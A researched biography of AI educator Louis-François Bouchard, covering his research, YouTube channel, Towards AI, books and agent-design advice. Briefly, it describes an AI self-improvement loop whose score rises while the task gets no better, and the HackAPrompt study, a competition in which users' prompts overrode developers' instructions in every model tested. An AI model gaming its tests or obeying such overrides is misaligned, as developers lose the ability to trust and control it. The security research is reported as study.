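# Louis-François Bouchard: career from Montreal research to AI teaching and Towards AI

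## Engineering studies, research and a first AI job in Montreal

Louis-François Bouchard is an engineer from Montreal who explains artificial intelligence online under the name What's AI. He is also co-founder and chief technology officer of Towards AI, a company that publishes AI articles, courses and books. Before that, he spent several years at Montreal's engineering schools, first working with factory robots and then in computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. Most public information about those years comes from Bouchard himself or from short speaker and instructor biographies.

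### ÉTS, Polytechnique Montréal and Mila

On his website, Bouchard mentions graduate work "at ÉTS, Mila, and Polytechnique Montréal" without making clear how many degrees this involved. Of the three, only ÉTS and Polytechnique Montréal are universities that grant degrees.

École de technologie supérieure (ÉTS) is an engineering university within the Université du Québec, and both names appear on the title pages of theses such as Belkacemi's *Développement et validation d'une méthode de comptage de lamelles* (2021). ÉTS has about 11,000 students, most of them undergraduates, according to its *International Fact Sheet 2021-2022*. Polytechnique Montréal is a separate engineering school affiliated with the Université de Montréal, as the title page of Blouin's *Conception d'un système de vision par ordinateur pour la détection automatique* (2014) shows.

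Mila is the AI research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. Its students do their research there but enrol at a partner university, so Mila's *Directory* lists each student's degree and university, such as "PhD - Polytechnique Montréal" or "PhD - McGill University". A doctoral student described as being at both Mila and Polytechnique is therefore doing one doctorate.

AI Engineer's *Louis-François Bouchard*, a 2026 speaker biography from a conference series, places Bouchard's engineering studies at ÉTS and his doctoral research at Mila and Polytechnique, which fits the other evidence. He did his master's in between, and all the public information about it suggests he did it at ÉTS.

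### From factory robots to computer vision

The fullest account of Bouchard's early years is *Interview with Louis Bouchard* (2021), published by Onalytica, a marketing firm that profiles online experts. Bouchard describes drifting into engineering. He was good at mathematics, had no career in mind, and at each stage chose the path that kept the most options open, following most of his friends. His degree was in automated production engineering, a general programme around industrial robots that combined mathematics, mechanics, electrical work and programming.

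He did not like it. After three years and four four-month internships, he had learned mainly that he did not want to work in a factory "with robots without human interactions". That is how he describes most of the placements. He liked programming but did not like doing it alone.

In the last year of his degree, he discovered computer vision, and through it the rest of AI. He did his final-year project in computer vision and opened an Instagram account to test his understanding by explaining what he was learning. He started his YouTube channel around the same time, when he was 23.

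Automated production at ÉTS already included machine vision, so the step from robots to images was shorter than it may look. A decade earlier, Moffette had earned a master's in the same field with a system for reading the nutrition facts off a food label (*Extraction des informations nutritionnelles d'une étiquette alimentaire par vision artificielle*, 2011). The overlap may also explain why a biography of Bouchard from O'Reilly, the technical publisher, calls his degree "systems engineering", which is probably another name for the same programme.

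According to his biography on O'Reilly's page, Bouchard began working in AI in 2019, when, still an engineering student, he won an emoji classification contest and found that he enjoyed applying research to real problems. Classification means assigning each input a label from a fixed list. The biography gives no organiser, number of entrants or description of the task, and Bouchard doesn't mention the contest when he tells Onalytica how he found the field. The claim that he won rests on this biography alone, which ends by promoting Towards AI's courses.

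### Master's research under Matthew Toews

O'Reilly dates the master's to 2020. Bouchard told Onalytica that it was a research degree in computer vision and called the supervisor, Matthew Toews, "amazing". The degree was probably from ÉTS, where Toews taught. A message in an ÉTS magazine lists Toews among the professors whose publications had put the school first in Quebec and sixth in Canada for computer vision in CSRankings.

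No thesis by Bouchard appears to be public. Bouchard, Toews and Mohsen Ben Lazreg, all with ÉTS addresses, wrote two versions of one piece of research. Neither is labelled as thesis work, but the supervisor, subject and dates all fit. *U(1) Symmetry-breaking Observed in Generic CNN Bottleneck Layers* (Bouchard, Ben Lazreg and Toews, 2022) is the first version. *Coloring Deep CNN Layers with Activation Hue Loss* (Bouchard, Ben Lazreg and Toews, 2023) is the second, and is easier to follow. The 2023 version gives their address as the Department of Systems Engineering, which fits the name O'Reilly's biography uses for Bouchard's degree.

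Both concern convolutional neural networks (CNNs), for years the standard tool for recognising images. A CNN passes a picture through many layers, each of which slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at every position. These responses are called activations, and one filter's activations across the whole picture form a channel. A colour photograph starts with three channels, for red, green and blue. Near the end of DenseNet-201, one of the networks in the study, the picture has shrunk to a 7 by 7 grid with 1,920 channels.

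The idea comes from how hue is defined. A grey pixel has equal amounts of red, green and blue, so all greys lie along one line. Any other colour lies off that line in some direction, and the angle of that direction is the hue. Bouchard and colleagues asked whether deep layers have something similar. If all 1,920 channels respond equally, their responses give no information about what the picture shows. The direction in which the responses depart from equality may indicate the class of object, much as hue indicates colour.

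They first examined networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. They stored the activations of labelled pictures with their positions on the grid, then found the ten most similar stored entries for each position in a new picture. Matches from pictures of the same class tended to lie near the centre of the image and towards one side, at an angle typical of that class. Matches from unrelated classes were scattered around the edge. This surprised the team, because ordinary training does not specify where in the image plane information about a class should go.

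So they tried giving it one. In ordinary training the correct answer is a "one-hot" label, a list of zeros with a single one at the right class, and the loss is a number measuring how far the network's prediction is from it. Bouchard and colleagues also gave each class an arbitrary point on a circle, with the classes spread at equal angles, and made the network predict the coordinates of that point as well. The total loss is the sum of the two parts:

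L = L(one-hot) + L(hue)

For M classes, the hue part first takes the distance between the predicted point and the point of each class i and divides it by 2M, giving dᵢ. It then rewards the network when the correct class c has the smallest distance:

L(hue) = −log( exp(−d_c) / Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ) )

They trained networks from scratch on nine image collections, with and without the extra term. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly for five of the nine.

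| Image collection | ResNet-18, one-hot | ResNet-18, with hue | EfficientNet-B0, one-hot | EfficientNet-B0, with hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 41.5 | 52.3 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| Bird species | 38.8 | 53.1 | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| Indoor scenes | 48.7 | 62.2 | 54.6 | 54.8 |
| Car models | 35.8 | 80.1 | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| ImageNet | 63.5 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 71.7 |

Accuracy rose in all eighteen comparisons, but the size of the gains depended on the network. With EfficientNet-B0, the stronger network, eight of the nine gains are under two percentage points, and the gain on ImageNet is 0.3. The experiments used five-fold cross-validation, which repeats the training on different splits of the data, but the paper reports no spread between the runs, so it is hard to tell whether the smallest gains exceed chance. The ResNet-18 gains are far larger. The jump on car models seems to reflect a poor plain ResNet-18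 run more than the benefit of adding hue, since EfficientNet-B0 reached 78.8 per cent on the same cars without it. The abstract describes accuracy as improving "modestly", which seems right.

As written, the formula also makes the hue term too weak to steer training much. Two points on a circle of radius 1 are at most 2 apart, so dividing by 2M keeps each distance at or below 1/M. With 200 bird species, the entire term could vary by only about 0.01. Elsewhere the paper describes the term as the distance between the two points, which would affect training much more, and the experiments may have used that version. Because the angles are arbitrary, the point assigned to a class also has no connection to the angle that class showed in the pre-trained networks. The paper proposes letting the labels change during training as a next step.

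The 2022 version has an identical table of results but frames them much more ambitiously. Bouchard and colleagues compare the network to a lens focusing light, liken the pattern of activation to the "sombrero" potential of particle physics, and see a parallel with the neurons a fruit fly uses to keep its heading. They also include an experiment, dropped from the later paper, in which points on a circle worked better on the bird collection than points spread evenly over the plane or placed at the corners of a square. By October 2023 the paper had dropped the physics and relied only on the comparison with colour. This plainer version adds no evidence, but it claims about as much as the results support.

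The team's test cases included brain scans, which they used to check whether the stored activations could identify a person's sex or pick out members of the same family. Medical images later became the subject of Bouchard's doctorate, but he first took a job in illustration software.

### Head of AI at designstripe

When Onalytica published its interview on 1 October 2021, Bouchard was head of artificial intelligence at designstripe, a startup that made illustration software for people who cannot draw. Product Hunt's launch page, *designstripe*, describes a library of ready-made illustrations and an online editor where users swap objects for "intelligent variations" and adjust the style with sliders. Insight Partners' *Design(stripe) For the Rest of Us*, an investor's account, attributes the tool's appeal to its limits, which let an inexperienced user change a picture without breaking its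 proportions or straying from the company's brand colours. One of the founders had previously built PremiumBeat and sold it to the stock-image company Shutterstock, according to the newsletter Quild.

Few details of the job itself are on record. Bouchard told Onalytica that he was working as a research scientist, that he was always exchanging ideas with colleagues, and that the theory and mathematics behind AI helped a great deal. After the internships, working with other people was evidently part of the appeal. The AI Engineer biography says he led AI development. Neither account links him to a particular feature. designstripe later launched an AI holiday card generator, but there is no evidence of whether Bouchard worked on it.

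The dates of the job are also unclear. O'Reilly mentions it, without naming the company, in the same sentence as the start of his master's in 2020. The interview confirms that he held the job in October 2021. No end date is public.

### A doctorate on medical images

In that interview, Bouchard was still undecided about a PhD. He began one at Polytechnique and Mila within about a year. O'Reilly's biography gives the field as "medical AI".

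A computer represents a scan as a grid of numbers. A magnetic resonance image (MRI) of the brain is a stack of slices, with one brightness value for each small cube of tissue. A vision system can classify the whole scan as showing a disease or not, detect an object and mark roughly where it is, or segment the scan by deciding whether each cube belongs to a structure such as a lesion. Segmentation lets a doctor measure the lesion and track its size between visits. To learn it, a network typically trains on scans in which specialists have outlined the structure by hand, and adjusts its filters until its outlines match theirs. A common difficulty is that a lesion may fill only a tiny part of the scan, so a network that labels everything healthy can be correct for nearly every cube and still miss the lesion. Researchers therefore change the loss to penalize missed lesions more heavily, and often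 have the network output an estimate of its uncertainty.

Mila's *Julien Cohen-Adad*, a profile of a Polytechnique professor and Mila member, gives examples of medical imaging research across the two institutions, including segmenting pathologies and using MRI physics to help models cope with new data. The profile is not evidence about Bouchard's own project, and public accounts do not name that project's precise topic or supervisor.

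In *I dropped out of my PhD*, Bouchard (2023) describes the daily work as reading papers, adapting code to large datasets, documenting the code, writing, and attending many meetings and workshops.

### Why Bouchard left, and the case for staying

In that essay, he explains why he stopped after one year. He had no complaint about the research or the people, and calls his supervisor "just perfect". But the work he looked forward to was on his videos and Towards AI, which he had by then co-founded, and he was fitting both around the doctorate at weekends. He wanted to see ideas quickly become something people could use. He had also learned from working for different companies that he needed full ownership of his work to stay motivated. Combining the doctorate with his other work was wearing him down, and he felt he was "doing two things halfway", though he adds that most of the stress was self-imposed.

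In the same essay, Bouchard recommends the PhD to people who want to become professors or would happily spend years on one hard problem, and says it suits them better than generalists. It builds skills he says he values: judging when to drop a line of work and when to keep digging, running a project alone, explaining results clearly, and carrying on when nothing works. The title also helps at companies the size of Google or Meta. To anyone hesitating, he passes on advice he once received to start and see. The worst outcome is stopping, and losing one year is better than losing four, though he does not consider even that year wasted.

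He then qualifies much of this. He writes that, apart from publishing at major conferences, people can develop the same skills at least as well in industry, especially in startups, while earning much more. Someone whose goal is to build AI models may not need the four years. The main remaining reason to do a PhD is enjoyment of the process, along with an academic career for those who want one. As Bouchard says himself, this is one person's view after one year of a doctorate, and he wrote it while announcing that he would now work on a company selling AI education outside universities. His advice to simply start also assumes that a student can leave as easily as he did, with a business already under way.

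### When did Bouchard leave?

According to his O'Reilly and AI Engineer biographies, Bouchard left his doctorate in 2024, but his essay *Why I Quit My PhD in AI* (Bouchard, 2023) was public before then. The copy on Towards AI's website is marked as last updated on 8 November 2023 and refers to an earlier post on his blog, though the blog version is now dated 1 December 2023. In both versions, he writes that he has decided to quit and that he was one year into the doctorate.

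In *Louis Bouchard*, an episode of the podcast AI Stories, Leiser introduces Bouchard as a PhD student at Mila and spends about twelve minutes on computer vision for medical images. This confirms the doctorate but not when it ended. Bouchard began it after the interview of 1 October 2021, when he was still undecided. If "one year" is roughly right, he began by about November 2022, a year before the copy of the essay on Towards AI's website.

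The essay is the better evidence for Bouchard's decision to leave, because he wrote it at the time and in the first person. He had made and announced the decision by 8 November 2023. The year 2024 appears only in the two later biographies, and neither includes an event from that year that marked his departure. The essay has no date for a formal withdrawal from Polytechnique, so the day he stopped being a student there is unknown.

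## The What's AI channel and the route into Towards AI

Bouchard started his Instagram account, and then the YouTube channel that competed with his doctorate for his time, as a way to study. He told Onalytica that explaining things on Instagram had helped him ace his courses. The YouTube channel probably began in January 2020, since he said in a podcast interview with the technology site HackerNoon around the end of 2021 that it would turn two in January.

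Bouchard told HackerNoon that he started What's AI to check that he understood the concepts and, as a native French speaker, to improve his spoken English. He said he was also about to begin a research master's without ever having read a research paper. Papers scared him and he struggled to motivate himself, so he decided to explain one every week, which would force him to read it to the end.

Bouchard's first videos defined basic terms such as "machine learning" rather than covering papers, and a text-to-speech program read the script. He liked the idea of explaining AI with AI, and he also wanted to stay anonymous, for reasons he could no longer recall. But the voice didn't sound human, so he switched to the more usual format of speaking into a microphone himself. He counts May 2020 as the start of the "real channel". By the time of the interview, he was releasing a video a week on top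 of about 40 hours of master's research and 20 hours at designstripe.

### From research paper to video

One early video, from around the start of 2021, covers *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, a 2020 paper by Esser and colleagues at Heidelberg University. It lasts less than seven minutes, and HackerNoon published the transcript. Bouchard begins with a one-sentence summary full of jargon, tells anyone who found it "like another language" that the video is for them, and spends the rest of the video explaining that sentence.

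Bouchard starts with Image GPT, a transformer that OpenAI had trained to take half the pixels of a picture and generate the other half. A transformer is a neural network that relates every item in a sequence to every other item. The results were impressive, but Bouchard explains that the method needed too much computation to go beyond pictures of 192 by 192 pixels. The problem is worse than he suggests, because a 4K picture has about 8.3 million pixels, 225 times as many, and comparing every pixel with every other would take about 50,000 times as many comparisons.

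He then explains why anyone would still want a transformer. Convolutional networks concentrate on neighbouring pixels, which makes them efficient but may limit what they can express. Esser and colleagues combined the two in two stages:

1. A convolutional network learns to compress pictures into codes from a "codebook" of visual parts, and to rebuild the pictures from those codes. A second network tries to tell the rebuilt pictures from real ones, which pushes the first to keep realistic detail.
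2. A transformer learns to predict the next code in a picture instead of the next pixel. If each code covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a sequence of 256 codes instead of 65,536 pixels.

Bouchard finishes by running the free demo, which generates a realistic landscape from a rough map of where the sky, grass and mountains should go. He links to the code and recommends reading the paper.

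The order works well, and a newcomer would understand why the method was needed, but the explanation is weakest on the method. Bouchard says the decoder prepares the picture for the transformer, but the encoder does that, and the decoder turns the codes back into a picture. He also says each image has its own codebook, but all images share one and differ only in which codes they use. These mistakes are understandable for a master's student explaining a new paper, and he calls the video "just an overview".

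His written introductions could also oversell. Bouchard opens *AI Generates 3D high-resolution reconstructions of people from 2D images* with the promise of an avatar that "looks just like you, even from the back". A single photograph from the front doesn't show the back, so the system has to guess it. The article covers *PIFuHD* (2020), a paper on building 3D models of people from photographs, whose abstract instead describes a technical trade-off. Accurate overall shape requires a view of the whole picture and accurate detail requires high resolution, but the available memory limits how far a system can do both.

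### From research papers to building with language models

Bouchard told HackerNoon that he avoided tracking his statistics because the plateaus discouraged him, but he recalled that viewing picked up when he started using his own voice. He said that publishing articles on Medium, including through Towards AI's publication there, brought in readers interested in data science. His audience jumped again at the end of 2020, when he posted a list of the year's best papers with short explanations and many people shared it. SIGGRAPH, the computer graphics conference, included *2020: A Year Full of Amazing AI Papers* (Bouchard, 2020) in its news list that December.

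He added a newsletter in 2021 and a podcast in early 2023. In *The What's AI Podcast by Louis-François Bouchard*, he says he made the podcast to show what people in AI do and the different paths they took to get there. Podstatus listed 45 episodes as of April 2025. His GitHub account, louisfb01, hosts free guides. One introduces complete beginners to machine learning, and another covers large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and generate text in reply to a prompt.

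The index of articles on Bouchard's website shows how his subject changed. In 2021, most titles are about images and video, such as relighting portraits, trying on hairstyles and turning photographs into 3D models. In 2022, most are about image generation until the end of the year, when ChatGPT appeared and he published explainers on it and on prompting within weeks. By 2024, seven titles concern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetching relevant documents and giving them to a language model before it answers. In 2026, most are about AI agents, language models that choose the next steps and use tools to finish a task.

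Bouchard's early videos were for anyone curious about a new result, while his recent articles are mostly for developers with something to build. He still covers research, but he says on his 2026 "about" page that he usually approaches it by asking "what is actually useful here?" This change in audience followed the field's move towards language models. It also suited Towards AI, which was by then selling courses on building with them, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

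### Audience

The channel has grown steadily but is still smaller than Learn AI Together, the Discord community Bouchard started alongside it.

| Date | Audience | Size | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2022 | YouTube followers | over 23,000 | HackerNoon |
| Around January 2022 | Learn AI Together members | 20,000 | Bouchard |
| By June 2022 | Learn AI Together members | 25,000 | Towards AI |
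| July 2026 | YouTube subscribers | over 73,000 | Bouchard |
| July 2026 | Learn AI Together members | over 100,000 | Bouchard |

The 2026 figures come from two pages on Bouchard's website, *My videos* and *Learn AI Together*. The Hive Index, an outside directory, lists roughly 96,000 members for the Discord community on its page *About Learn AI Together*, which is close to his number. Membership is a weak measure of activity, since people can join a free server and never return. Bouchard mentions in the video on transformers that over 80 per cent of his viewers had not subscribed, so subscriptions understate his audience.

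### Sponsors and early access from NVIDIA

Bouchard accepts sponsorship for his videos only if the product is useful to his audience. He has also disclosed sponsors in his written work. *2021*, his review of that year's papers, thanks Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine learning experiments, for sponsoring the list and his other work. In the same passage he advertises the company's product, claiming that setting it up "will change your life as it did for me".

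In the 2021 interview with Onalytica, Bouchard said he was "affiliated" with the chipmaker NVIDIA and had access to early releases that he could discuss in his videos, but he didn't say whether NVIDIA paid him. He also named it as the company he especially liked, because of the way it works with researchers.

Bouchard covered NVIDIA often in the following years. His index includes explainers of its image and 3D models, interviews with its staff and, in 2023, a giveaway of one of its graphics cards. According to one 2022 summary, an NVIDIA image generator produces better results than its main rivals, DALL·E and Stable Diffusion. NVIDIA published a lot of research in the areas he followed, so he would probably have covered much of it anyway. Still, early access gives a creator a reason to stay on good terms with a company, and viewers should know about that access when judging such comparisons.

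By November 2026, he was also earning from referrals. The current version of *Learn AI Together* includes disclosed affiliate links to courses, books and a paid mentorship programme run by Towards AI. Bouchard has not published his income from any of these sources.

### Statements on AI risk and ethics

In 2021, Bouchard said he aimed to demystify AI and "sensitize people about the risks of using it". "Sensitize" is probably a literal translation of the French *sensibiliser*, which means to make people aware.

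Bouchard told Onalytica that ethics was the biggest challenge for companies using AI. He thought engineers would always find a way around technical problems, but that some people avoid responsibility, which he said they must not do with AI. He wanted governments to work more closely with professors, researchers and companies so that laws could adapt faster and more reliably, though he proposed no particular law. He also said large technology companies should invest in research on ethics and governance to protect people's rights.

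Asked about the future, he called himself "a poor guesser". He predicted only that hardware would improve and make older ideas workable, and said researchers should therefore revisit papers from the 1950s to the 1990s. A few months later, he told HackerNoon that the adoption of AI scared him a little because governments were "a lot behind". But he sided with neither the optimists nor the people who fear a singularity, in which AI improves beyond human control, and described himself as agnostic on the question, as he is about religion.

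In December 2021, the data science site KDnuggets republished Bouchard's review of the year. In it, Bouchard (2021) welcomed the attention to bias, governance and transparency and warned that "we ought to be careful" about which technologies to apply. Discussing a deepfake detector, he asked how courts can rely on video evidence if AI can fabricate it. A year earlier, he had published a five-minute guide to making deepfakes. Such a guide can be consistent with his concern, since seeing how easily a fake is made can teach people to distrust video, but his early work put much more effort into showing what AI could do than into what might go wrong.

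Bouchard's later statements are mostly about specific problems. His index includes a piece on OpenAI's measures to make DALL·E 2 safer (2022), a podcast interview with the ethics specialist Auxane Boch (2023), and pieces on security flaws in AI-written code (2024) and the effect of AI on jobs (2025). In the last of these, he argues that adapting is better than panicking. Two articles from April 2026 are about agents. One covers bias, which can grow when an agent acts on its own because a small skew in one decision carries over into the next. The other covers systems that improve themselves by generating a change, testing it and keeping it if the score goes up. If the test measures the wrong thing, the system's score rises without the system getting better at the task.

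Bouchard's descriptions of his work have changed more than his choice of topics. In 2021, he wrote about making people aware of AI's risks. By February 2025, he had changed the wording to AI's "potential and risks" in a channel description, *What's AI by Louis-François Bouchard*. On his 2026 "about" page, he doesn't mention risks. He writes about the gap between software that runs and software that "works reliably enough to matter", and advises developers to add tests before complexity. The 2021 sentence is still on his videos page, but it is probably left over from an older version, since the page also has a guide to learning AI "in 2022".

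Some of what he used to call risk is a matter of reliability. A developer who tests a medical chatbot properly will catch some of its dangerous mistakes. Testing does little about the problems he raised in 2021 that depend on other people, such as companies that avoid responsibility or laws that come too late. He has said much less about those problems since, and he doesn't take a position in any of these statements on whether advanced AI could escape human control.

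### Learn AI Together and its acquisition

Bouchard started the Learn AI Together server. He told HackerNoon that he opened it in May 2020, but Towards AI later gave the date as June. He had found only Facebook groups and Reddit, where people could post but not easily chat or join a call. He meant the server for anyone learning or working in AI, and kept it separate from his videos.

Bouchard first advertised the Discord server on his own accounts and recruited administrators from among members who liked helping others. Discord then made it an official partner and featured it in the platform's search, which brought in many more people. The server also gave Bouchard company while he studied and worked from home during the pandemic.

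Towards AI was already publishing Bouchard's articles when it bought his Discord community in 2022. It had its own Discord community by January 2021. The acquisition became public between 31 March and 7 June 2022, because the company's announcement is marked as last updated on 7 June and refers to a change of ownership "earlier this year", which Towards AI had made public on 31 March.

Towards AI did not disclose a price. Bouchard was to join as "a shareholder, co-founder and Head of Community" and keep running the server. The shares may have been some or all of the payment, but neither side said so. Towards AI called the deal an acquisition, while Bouchard called it a "merger". The two can differ legally, but his word fits the practical arrangement, since he stayed in charge of his community after bringing it into the company.

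Bouchard said that members had been asking for organised events and that the fast-growing server needed professional support. Louie Peters, Towards AI's chief executive, promised courses, discussions and competitions, and planned to integrate the community slowly with the rest of the business. Bouchard told members that the community "won't change a bit".

The community changed somewhat, as Peters had planned. In the first community newsletter, Towards AI's *Learn to Build*, Bouchard addresses both the "Towards AI family" and viewers of his YouTube channel. The server now has private rooms for people who have bought courses, though Bouchard says that joining, asking questions and getting feedback on projects are still free.

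### Who founded Towards AI, and when?

Towards AI says its work began in 2019, while O'Reilly and AI Engineer say in their biographies of Bouchard that he co-founded it in 2022. Both dates are correct because they refer to different companies.

The first, Towards AI Co, came out of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department in 2019, and Roberto Iriondo owned all of it. In the press release of 31 March 2022, Towards AI announced that a new Delaware company, Towards AI, Inc., had bought the first company's assets and taken over the name. Peters led the new company, and Iriondo stayed on as a shareholder and adviser. The company says in its newsletter, as Peters does, that Towards AI has educated developers "since 2019", which includes the years under Iriondo.

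Towards AI now lists Iriondo, Denis Piffaretti, Peters and Bouchard as its four co-founders. The March press release also says "four AI enthusiasts" set up the new company, but these were probably not the same four people. Iriondo was the seller, and the later announcement says Bouchard "will join". That leaves Peters and perhaps Piffaretti from the current list, though neither announcement mentions Piffaretti.

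"Co-founder" therefore means something different for each of them. Iriondo built the original publication, and Peters helped establish the company that bought it. Bouchard received the title, along with shares and a job, when he joined, at most about ten weeks after that company announced itself. Startups often give the title to people who arrive early and bring something important, and a community of 25,000 was important to a business that wanted to teach AI. It is fair to say that he co-founded the present company in 2022, but he did not start the publication or set up the company that bought it. Leiser goes too far in calling him simply the "founder" of Towards AI.

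Bouchard said in 2022 that he co-founded Towards AI because his goals were close to those of Peters and his community needed money and staff. O'Reilly's biography says that a gap between academia and industry inspired him, which may well have been part of his thinking too. His first job there reflected his focus on community, and he was still signing the newsletter as "Co-founder & Head of Community" in spring 2024.

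## Co-authored work and the role of chief technology officer

In 2023, while Bouchard was still working on Towards AI around his doctorate, he was the fourth of ten authors on *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a paper about the security of language models. It lists both Mila and Towards AI as his affiliations. The team ran a worldwide competition to make language models disobey their instructions, and more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. The prompts showed that a user's text could override a developer's instructions in all three models tested. The author list marks Schulhoff and Pinto as equal contributors, but neither it nor Bouchard's biographies describe his role.

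### *Building LLMs for Production*

His next co-authored work, *Building LLMs for Production* (Bouchard and Peters, 2024), was closer to the company's business. Towards AI published it in May 2024, with Bouchard and Louie Peters named on the cover. In *The AI Engineer's toolkit* (Bouchard, 2024), a post announcing the book, Bouchard says the company spent a year and a half on it with about a dozen graduates and experts. The book was therefore more of a team effort than the two names suggest, and there is no public breakdown of who wrote what.

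*Building LLMs for Production* (2024) is for people who know some Python and want to build a product on a language model. According to the chapter list on O'Reilly's page, the first three chapters explain how language models work and why they produce false information. The fourth covers prompting, and the fifth builds a simple RAG system from scratch. The next four introduce the software frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex, the preparation of documents for search, and advanced RAG. The last three cover agents, fine-tuning (training an existing model further on examples of a task) and deployment. Evaluation, which Bouchard now gives far more weight, has only a section in the third chapter and another in the chapter on advanced RAG.

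Towards AI updated the book in October 2024. The company's announcement, *Building LLMs for Production Gets a Massive Update!* (Towards AI, 2024), lists a new chapter on preparing and indexing documents, the tutorial on building RAG from scratch, and more on running open models with cloud providers. Towards AI calls this version the "second edition" in *Why There's No Better Time to Learn LLM Development*.

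Bouchard seems to count differently. He says in *The fastest way into my work*, a guide to his projects, that he is still working on the second edition. But he says on *AI Engineering For Production*, the page for his new book with Peters, that they set out to update the first book but "didn't write a second edition" because the field had changed too much. The guide is probably out of date. The new book gives more space to evaluation, monitoring and the software that runs a model's tools and handles its failures. They announced that it would launch on 10 November 2026.

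The 2024 book has received little independent comment. Some of its most prominent praise comes from people connected to it or its authors. Jerry Liu, who calls it the most comprehensive textbook on the subject, runs LlamaIndex, whose framework the book teaches. Jeremy Pinto of Mila, who also recommends it, co-wrote the HackAPrompt paper. On the page for the new book, Bouchard reports more than 10,000 copies sold and an average of 4.5 stars from 213 Amazon ratings.

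The book averages about 4.1 out of 5 from 51 ratings on Goodreads, but only a few people have written reviews. The most critical reviewer, writing in June 2025, praises the explanations of evaluation metrics and of shrinking models, but finds too little on hosting and serving a model in production, and says the book reads more like applied research than an engineering guide. The chapter list supports this, since one of the twelve chapters covers deployment and much of it is about making models smaller and faster. Another reader recommends the book as a reference for people who already know the basics.

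### The job at Towards AI

Bouchard joined Towards AI as head of community and is now its chief technology officer. Much of what the company sells is teaching, so his job is partly teaching. He says he works on courses, the community, technical content and training for companies.

The courses range from Python for beginners to building agents. The AI engineering certification has more than 90 lessons, and *AI for Work* is open to people who don't program. Towards AI also produced an earlier series with the chipmaker Intel and the software company Activeloop. For business customers, it trains staff, advises on system design and builds custom software, according to AI Engineer's company profile. This software includes tools that process receipts or find public tenders. Bouchard says lessons from these projects feed into the courses. The company has more than 15 AI practitioners, and the public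 descriptions don't separate his technical work from theirs.

Towards AI says it has taught more than 500,000 people since 2019. It gave the same number in *Meet Our Instructors*, where its claim of five years of experience suggests a date of about 2024, and again in August 2026, so the total is rough and rarely updated. Elsewhere on its website, the company gives the count as "100,000+ students". That may cover only people who took courses, while the larger number also includes tutorial readers, but the company doesn't explain the difference. It also reports more than 200,000 newsletter readers.

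### One agent or several

Bouchard's engineering advice in 2026 is to begin with "the boring thing that works" and to add evaluations before complexity. An evaluation runs a system on a fixed set of cases and scores the results. Without one, a developer can't tell whether a new component has improved anything.

He applies the first half of this advice to agents in *Multi-agent is becoming the new overengineering* (Bouchard, 2025), which he reviewed in July 2026. If a developer can write down the steps in advance, a fixed workflow is enough. A support desk always classifies a ticket before sending it to the right team, so a model has no reason to choose the order. An agent is useful when the next step depends on what the last one turned up, such as a failed search or incomplete data. Bouchard would use several agents only if:

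- independent tasks need to run at the same time
- one agent has too many instructions, tools and documents to work well
- the system has to connect to agents that someone else controls
- security or legal rules require separation.

His main example is a marketing company that wanted AI to write emails, text messages and promotions. The company planned more than a dozen agents, including separate ones for content, structure, spam prevention, security and scoring. Bouchard argued for one agent with specialised tools, because each decision depended on the others. The template affects the text, personalisation depends on both the text and the customer's data, and the final check must cover everything. Separate agents would each have had access to only part of the job and could have lost information when handing it over.

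The specialists became tools, while one agent kept the full context and made the final decisions. The validation tool could use its own model and instructions, and ordinary code could enforce the character limit on a text message.

AI Engineer describes this as a real project in which Bouchard replaced the proposed design. The reasoning is convincing for work this closely connected. Bouchard also says the simpler system is cheaper and easier to debug "with the same capabilities", but he gives no measurements, and the larger system was only a plan.

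He recommends a single agent for tasks that need fewer than about 10 to 20 tools, because the model has to read every tool's description before choosing one. An application can reduce the number of tools the model sees at once by offering different tools on different calls, although changing the list may make those calls more expensive. He therefore overstates the case when he says that splitting the tools between agents is the only way to reduce that number.

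Towards AI's team started with one agent for its own article generator but needed two, because research required many tools and the freedom to change direction, while writing required strict rules and repeated checks. The research agent now saves its findings in a file that the writing agent works from.

### Talks and workshops in 2026

Bouchard taught this research-and-writing design at AI Engineer Europe 2026, in a two-hour workshop with Samridhi Vaid of Towards AI and Paul Iusztin of the education business Decoding AI. They also covered how to test such a system on examples not used to develop it, to check that it works on new cases.

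He took part in two sessions at the AI Engineer World's Fair in San Francisco. In an online keynote, he and Iusztin presented a way to store notes, videos and code as linked text files that agents can search across projects. The 10,994 notes in the talk's title belong to Iusztin. The other session was a workshop with Vaid and Omar Solano on managing the information an agent is given during a long conversation. Bouchard also spoke at Uphill Conf in Bern and at the University of San Diego.

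### What the AI tutor experiments found

The World's Fair workshop has the most published evidence supporting it. Towards AI gives its students an AI tutor, a single agent that answers questions using course lessons and software documentation. Each time a student sends a message, the application sends the model the whole conversation again, including documents the tutor looked up earlier. These documents make up most of the text.

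Developers often control this growth with compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary. Bouchard recommended it in *10 Context Management Techniques That Actually Work*, saying that serious agents rely on compaction "instead of blindly stuffing everything into the prompt". The tutor summarised older messages once the history passed 30,000 tokens, the word fragments that providers use to measure and bill text. It also deleted old tool results.

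In their workshop, *Context Engineering in 2026*, Bouchard, Solano and Vaid (2026) compared these settings with keeping everything. Bouchard (2026) gives fuller results in an article with the same title. In each test, the student mentioned a fact at the start, such as being weak at evaluating RAG systems. About ten real course questions followed, and then the student asked which topic to practise. The team rejected runs in which compaction had not yet happened, since those would not have tested it.

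| Model | Measure | Full history | With summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Cost per turn | $0.11 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Wait for the first token | 17 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Memory questions answered correctly | 92% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Cost per turn | $0.0063 | $0.0196 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Memory questions answered correctly | 95% | 32% |

Keeping everything was better on every measure. Repeated summaries seemed to harm memory the most. Runs with two or three rounds of compaction still answered the memory questions, but those with five or six answered only a third. Each round reduced roughly 150,000 tokens to 1,700, and later summaries also compressed the earlier ones.

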